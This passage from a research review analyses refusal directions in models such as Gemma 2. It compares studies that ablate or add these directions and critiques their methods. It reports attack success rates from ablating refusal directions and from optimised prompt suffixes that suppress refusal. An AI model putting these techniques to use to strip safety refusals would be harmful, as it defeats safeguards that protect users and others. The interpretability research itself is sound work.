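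To find such directions, they added a term to the RDO loss that penalises the squared change in each cosine similarity. They found a direction in Gemma 2 2B that suppresses refusal and, in their plots, the DIM direction and this one barely affect each other. They then repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be independent of the DIM direction and all those found earlier.

In each model they tested, this produced several directions whose removal worked better than removing a random vector, but the attack success rate (ASR) declined as the search went on. They report an ASR of about 36% for the first independent direction. That figure is probably for Gemma 2 2B, in which case it is less than half the 78.6% they measured for the DIM direction on that model. They offer the same two explanations as for the cone with an independence requirement. The search may be harder, or there may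 be a limited number of independent directions.

#### Removing them together

When Wollschläger and colleagues jointly removed independent directions from Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate (ASR) rose with each added direction. With four or more directions, the ASR exceeded the difference-in-means (DIM) result, though the gains diminished after the fourth. Removing several DIM directions from different layers brought no such improvement. The researchers take this as evidence that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal rather than different manifestations of one mechanism.

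The result counts against the simplest account, in which the component along the DIM direction determines whether the model refuses. Removing the first independent direction leaves that component nearly unchanged, yet the model answers about a third of the requests. Something other than the DIM component must have changed for those requests.

A single controlling direction other than the DIM direction is harder to exclude. Ablating a direction removes a share of the controlling component equal to the squared cosine similarity between the two directions, and for orthogonal directions these shares add up to at most 1. Representationally independent directions have to be nearly orthogonal, because otherwise ablating one would immediately change the other. So if four of them together remove at least as much of the controlling component as the DIM direction does, the DIM direction can remove no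 more than half, which puts it at least 45° from the controlling direction. An angle that large would be surprising for a direction with an ASR of almost 80%, although small removals can compound over many layers.

The comparison with several DIM directions is a fairly weak control, because those directions are probably similar to one another. Winninger's five cone directions in Qwen 2.5 7B were orthogonal but not selected for independence, and removing all five worked little better than removing one. This could mean that independence matters, but it could also be because one cone direction already worked well, which left less room for improvement than there is with the individually weak independent directions. A fairer control would use orthogonal RDO directions from the same model that are individually as strong as the independent ones.

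#### What matching cosine similarities cannot rule out

The condition concerns only how two directions affect each other. Both can still act on a third quantity that decides the outcome.

Suppose a later layer writes the sum of the first two coordinates into the third, and the model refuses if the third exceeds 6. The activation (5, 5, 0) becomes (5, 5, 10), and the model refuses. Ablating b₁ before that layer gives (0, 5, 5), so the model answers, and the component along b₂ is still 5. Ablating b₂ instead gives (5, 0, 5), so the model also answers, and the component along b₁ is still 5. (The cosine similarities change because the vector is much shorter, but this effect is small when a direction makes up little of the activation.) Neither direction influences the other, but both affect refusal through the same sum and threshold.

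This toy model can also reproduce the joint-ablation result. For a prompt at (9, 2, 0), ablating b₁ leads to an answer but ablating b₂ does not. For a prompt at (9, 9, 0), only ablating both leads to an answer. Across varied prompts, ablating either direction alone would have a modest success rate, and ablating both would have a higher one.

If two complete mechanisms could each trigger a refusal independently, the model would still refuse prompts that set off both after one was removed. But removing any one of the independent directions has some effect, which suggests that many refusals depend on several directions at once. The directions may be separate inputs to a common decision, much like the secondary directions that seem to feed a dominant one in Pan and colleagues' fine-tuned model.

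Wollschläger and colleagues enforced independence only over the first 90% of layers, because enforcing it near the output constrained what the model could write. This makes sense because two directions that both lead to a refusal must eventually change some of the same word probabilities. But it means the effects of separate directions could still converge in the last 10% of layers.

The loss also penalizes the same relative change less when a direction is only weakly expressed. An ablation that halves a cosine similarity of 0.4 produces a squared change of 0.04, while one that halves a similarity of 0.04 produces a squared change of 0.0004. A search can therefore lower the penalty by finding directions with small components in the activations. Reporting relative changes would show whether this happened.

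#### Whether prompts can reach these directions

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether text can act on these directions. They optimised strings to add to harmful prompts, with the aim of reducing the expression of the first independent direction. The strings greatly reduced it and made the model comply 36% of the time, about as often as ablation did.

So text can change how strongly the direction is expressed, which makes the direction less likely to be an artefact of the intervention. The match between the two success rates is weaker evidence because the optimisation also rewarded strings for making the model begin with an affirmative reply. Some of the 36% may have come from other changes in the activations. It would help to know how often strings optimised only for an affirmative reply succeed, and whether they also reduce the direction's expression.

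### Following the directions through the network

Tracing the effects of an added direction is a more direct way to count mechanisms. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha did this for three kinds of refusal vector: a DIM vector, one trained to predict the words of the desired response, and one trained on pairs of better and worse responses. The vectors' pairwise cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42.

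For each vector, they looked for a circuit, a set of connections between the model's components that carries most of the steering effect. They scored every connection by how much it contributed to the difference between the steered and unsteered responses. Then they steered the model again while holding the connections outside the circuit at their unsteered values. In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit of about 900 of the 8,790 connections from the steering layer onwards preserved 85% of the DIM vector's effect.

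The circuits for the three vectors were nearly the same. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, any two overlapped by about 90% or more of the smaller circuit. A circuit found with one vector also preserved most of the effect of another, while random circuits of twice the size preserved less than 10%.

This is good evidence that quite different directions can act through the same mechanism. Cheng and colleagues could also set 85% to 96% of a vector's coordinates to zero and keep most of its effect, and some of the coordinates that mattered were the same across methods. Much of the angle between two refusal vectors may therefore come from coordinates that have little effect on refusal.

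However, they applied all three vectors at the same layer and traced only what followed, so the model could still have separate detectors in earlier layers. The vectors also had the same purpose, and nobody had selected them to be independent, so representationally independent directions might still use different circuits. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) extends the search to the earlier connections that build the refusal vector. It disables those connections, then tests whether restoring the vector's component reverses the effect. Comparing these earlier circuits for two independent directions would show whether the model builds the directions separately.

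*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) considers the same two possibilities for Gemma 2 9B, asking whether distinct circuits implement refusal independently or distinct upstream classifiers feed later processing. It splits the refusal direction into two components built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Steering with one produces refusals in the language of content safety, while steering with the other produces deflections in which the model talks about itself. The self-referential component has a detectable effect from layer 9 that stays roughly constant, but the effect of the content-safety component appears only at layer 20.

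Different starting points suggest different upstream processing. By layer 31, however, removing the content-safety component also affected the other kind of prompt. It also changed the responses from first-person refusals to impersonal warnings that a request was dangerous. The two routes seem to have begun sharing a mechanism for writing refusals, as one would expect if separate classifiers had a common output.

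### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues asked whether a model refuses for different reasons along different directions, rather than searching for several directions behind the refusal of harmful requests. They published the study in February 2026 and later revised it substantially.

They computed one DIM direction for each of eleven categories by contrasting 32 prompts from that category with 32 harmless ones. Seven categories concern safety or content policy: two general safety sets, hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, and over-refusal. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, exceed the model's abilities, or treat the model as a person.

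In Gemma 2 9B, cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The average was 0.71 among the seven safety directions, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the two groups. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, since directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95. Some of the similarity may arise because ten of the eleven directions were computed using harmless prompts from the same pool.

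The directions could still reflect subject matter instead of reasons for refusing. To check this, Joad and colleagues sorted the prompts into 18 subject areas and found that every refusal category included many of these areas. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but change the expected kind of refusal, then steered the model with directions computed from the rewritten prompts. Turning safety requests into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the number of responses in the target style by between −3 and +7. They conclude that the directions mainly reflect the reason for refusal, but only one of the six rewrites clearly supports this.

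#### Adding each direction

The next experiment added each direction to Gemma 2 9B at increasing strengths. The table gives the percentages of harmful and harmless requests refused, in that order, for five of the eleven directions.

| Direction | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Crime | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
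| Treating the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 89 / 22 | 91 / 38 | 95 / 69 | 99 / 96 |

At the strongest setting, adding any of the directions makes the model refuse nearly everything. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions have nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, and act as a single control knob.

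The last column makes the directions look more alike than they are. With strong steering, the safety directions made the model refuse almost every harmless request, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse fewer than half. The trade-offs also differ somewhat at equal refusal rates. The general safety direction reached 95% refusal of harmful requests with 25% over-refusal, while the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities reached it only with 69%. The curves are nearly flat in this range, so a few answers could explain much of that gap. The revised version acknowledges that the curves are distinguishable at moderate steering strength.

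The baseline is also puzzling. The study reports both refusal rates as 50% without steering, which would mean that weak steering *towards* refusal roughly halved the refusal rate for harmless requests. The 50% more likely reflects how the test set was assembled than how this model behaves on it.

The way the model refuses varies more visibly. For each direction, a judge model sorted the steered responses to 25 harmful prompts by the reason they gave. In Gemma, all refusals under the directions for impossible requests and for treating the model as a person cited the model's limitations. Under the direction for incomplete requests, 76% said the request was unclear. Refusals under the seven safety directions mostly cited safety or ethics.

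The pattern is less clear in the other two models. In Llama 3 8B, safety was the most common reason for refusal even with steering along the direction for treating the model as a person. In Qwen 7B, steering along the direction for incomplete requests made the model *stop* refusing 60% of the harmful prompts it had refused before, so at least that direction does not have the same effect in every model.

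#### Removing a direction

Ablation separates the categories better than addition does. The table gives the percentage of requests each model still refused after Joad and colleagues removed one direction derived from safety prompts.

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven safety categories, range | 0–15 | 2–43 | 0–17 |
| Treats the model as a person | 45 | 40 | 47 |
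| Incomplete | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| No determinate answer | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45 | 38 | 28 |

In Gemma, between a third and nearly half of the refusals unrelated to safety survived, compared with at most 15% of the safety refusals. The refusals unrelated to safety therefore seem to depend partly on something other than the safety direction. But more than half of them disappeared, so they are not fully independent of it.

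The figures for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because the test prompts were ones that Gemma had refused, and an unmodified Llama might have answered some of them. The first version of the study reported that a Llama model kept refusing 35% to 64% of requests in every category, and cited this as a sign of redundant paths. The revised version, which used a slightly different Llama model, reports much lower rates for most safety categories, so the redundancy explanation no longer has much support.

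The judge is another source of uncertainty. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 96% of the responses where the annotators agreed among themselves. But it also counted some clarifying questions as refusals, and annotators disagreed about those. Clarifying questions are especially common when a request is incomplete.

A single direction can suppress refusal across many categories. In Gemma, a direction averaged over clear-cut refusals from all eleven categories stopped 96% of safety refusals and 35% of other refusals. The best direction from a single category stopped only 18% of safety refusals and 5% of other refusals. Joad and colleagues read the failure of the single-category directions as strong evidence that Gemma has several refusal directions.

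Another comparison in the same experiment makes this reading doubtful. The researchers built two directions from WildGuardMix, the general safety dataset, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts for each. Removing one stopped 2% of Gemma's refusals, and removing the other stopped 76%. Directions from repeated samples of that dataset had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, so these two should have worked about equally well. They differed in how the researchers filtered the prompts, and perhaps in other ways. Because two directions for the same kind of refusal can differ this much, a weak result may have nothing to do with the category.

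Mixing categories was not enough either. When the researchers drew three prompts at random from each category, the resulting direction stopped only 35% to 46% of refusals on average in Gemma, Llama and Qwen 7B, and results varied widely between draws. The broad effect depends on which examples go into the average as well as how many kinds of refusal they cover.

### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used SAEs to investigate how different directions can have such similar effects. For each category, they ranked 16,384 SAE features in Gemma 2 9B by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They then compared the top 1,000 features across categories.

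The revised version reports that 878, 893 and 882 features appeared in all eleven lists at layers 9, 20 and 31. It calls these a shared core, and also describes a longer tail of features specific to one or a few kinds of refusal. Directions for different kinds of refusal would then be different mixtures of mostly the same features. For example, if the features f₁ and f₂ are orthogonal unit vectors, 3f₁ + f₂ and f₁ + 3f₂ use the same features but have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

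The reported core is too large to be right, because features common to all eleven lists must also be common to any two, and some pairs share only 787, 767 and 731 features at the three layers. The first version gave cores of 591, 517 and 421, which are possible given those overlaps. Even these smaller cores are far above chance, since two random lists of this length would share about 61 features and eleven would share essentially none.

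Long lists could still exaggerate the overlap. Each SAE feature is inactive on most inputs, so fewer than 1,000 may distinguish the two sets of prompts in a given category. If so, features that don't differ between the sets would fill the rest of the list, and a fixed rule for breaking ties would choose many of the same ones for every category. The shared pool of harmless prompts could also make the lists more alike. Repeating the comparison with the top 50 or 100 features would be a simple check.

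The causal test used only ten features per category. Adding the average of their directions at the strongest setting made Gemma refuse 71% to 100% of harmful requests and 65% to 100% of harmless ones. Random sets of features had much weaker effects, which did not increase steadily with strength. This shows that the top features are connected to refusal, but the test did not cover the hundreds of other features in the core, some of which may only detect unusual or harmful requests.

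The features' meanings are also uncertain. GPT-4 labelled them from the prompts that activated them most, and the same feature could get unrelated labels in different datasets. For example, GPT-4 labelled one feature as detecting missing input when given prompts from the combined data, but as detecting malware and doxxing when given the crime prompts. The feature might represent something more general that these prompts share, or the labels might just describe the dataset.

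Another result suggests that the contrast used to find the core mixes harmfulness with refusal. Joad and colleagues computed one direction from refused harmful prompts and another from refused harmless prompts, both relative to answered harmless prompts. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10, which should have been much higher if both mainly captured a common decision to refuse. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The low similarity could also mean that the labels for refused harmless prompts were unreliable, particularly if some were based on another model's responses.

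### Whether the two studies conflict

The experiments behind "multiple independent mechanisms" and "one control knob" test different things, so the two claims may be less incompatible than they sound. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised directions towards a single style of refusal, removed them, and counted the model's answers to harmful requests. Joad and colleagues computed directions by averaging over different kinds of requests, and drew their main conclusion from adding those directions.

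Strong addition is a poor way to count mechanisms. The either-or toy model has two separate detectors and refuses when either of the first two coordinates exceeds 3.5. Adding 5 along b₁ turns the harmless (1, 1, 3) into (6, 1, 3), and adding 5 along b₂ turns it into (1, 6, 3). The model refuses both. An experimenter who measured only refusal rates would see what looks like one mechanism, even though the model has two detectors. Refusal rates would also miss differences like the styles of refusal in Gemma.

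Joint ablation has the opposite weakness, because it can make several inputs to one mechanism look like separate mechanisms. In the toy model with a single sum, removing both inputs gave a higher success rate, even though the decision depended on one threshold.

Both sets of results would follow if a model had partly separate ways of recognising that it should not answer, all feeding into a shared mechanism for refusing. Removing one of these ways would then stop some refusals, and removing several would stop more. Strongly activating any of them would produce a refusal, with wording that depended on which one was activated. Overlapping circuits, like those in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, would be expected if the refusal mechanism were shared.

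However, the evidence for this arrangement comes from different models and different directions, and nobody has yet traced it in a single model. Gemma 2 2B is the obvious candidate, since it has both representationally independent directions and a known steering circuit. If the independent directions also used that circuit, they would be separate ways of controlling the same later mechanism. If each direction needed its own circuit all the way to the output, that would be much stronger evidence for several mechanisms than any measurement of angles.
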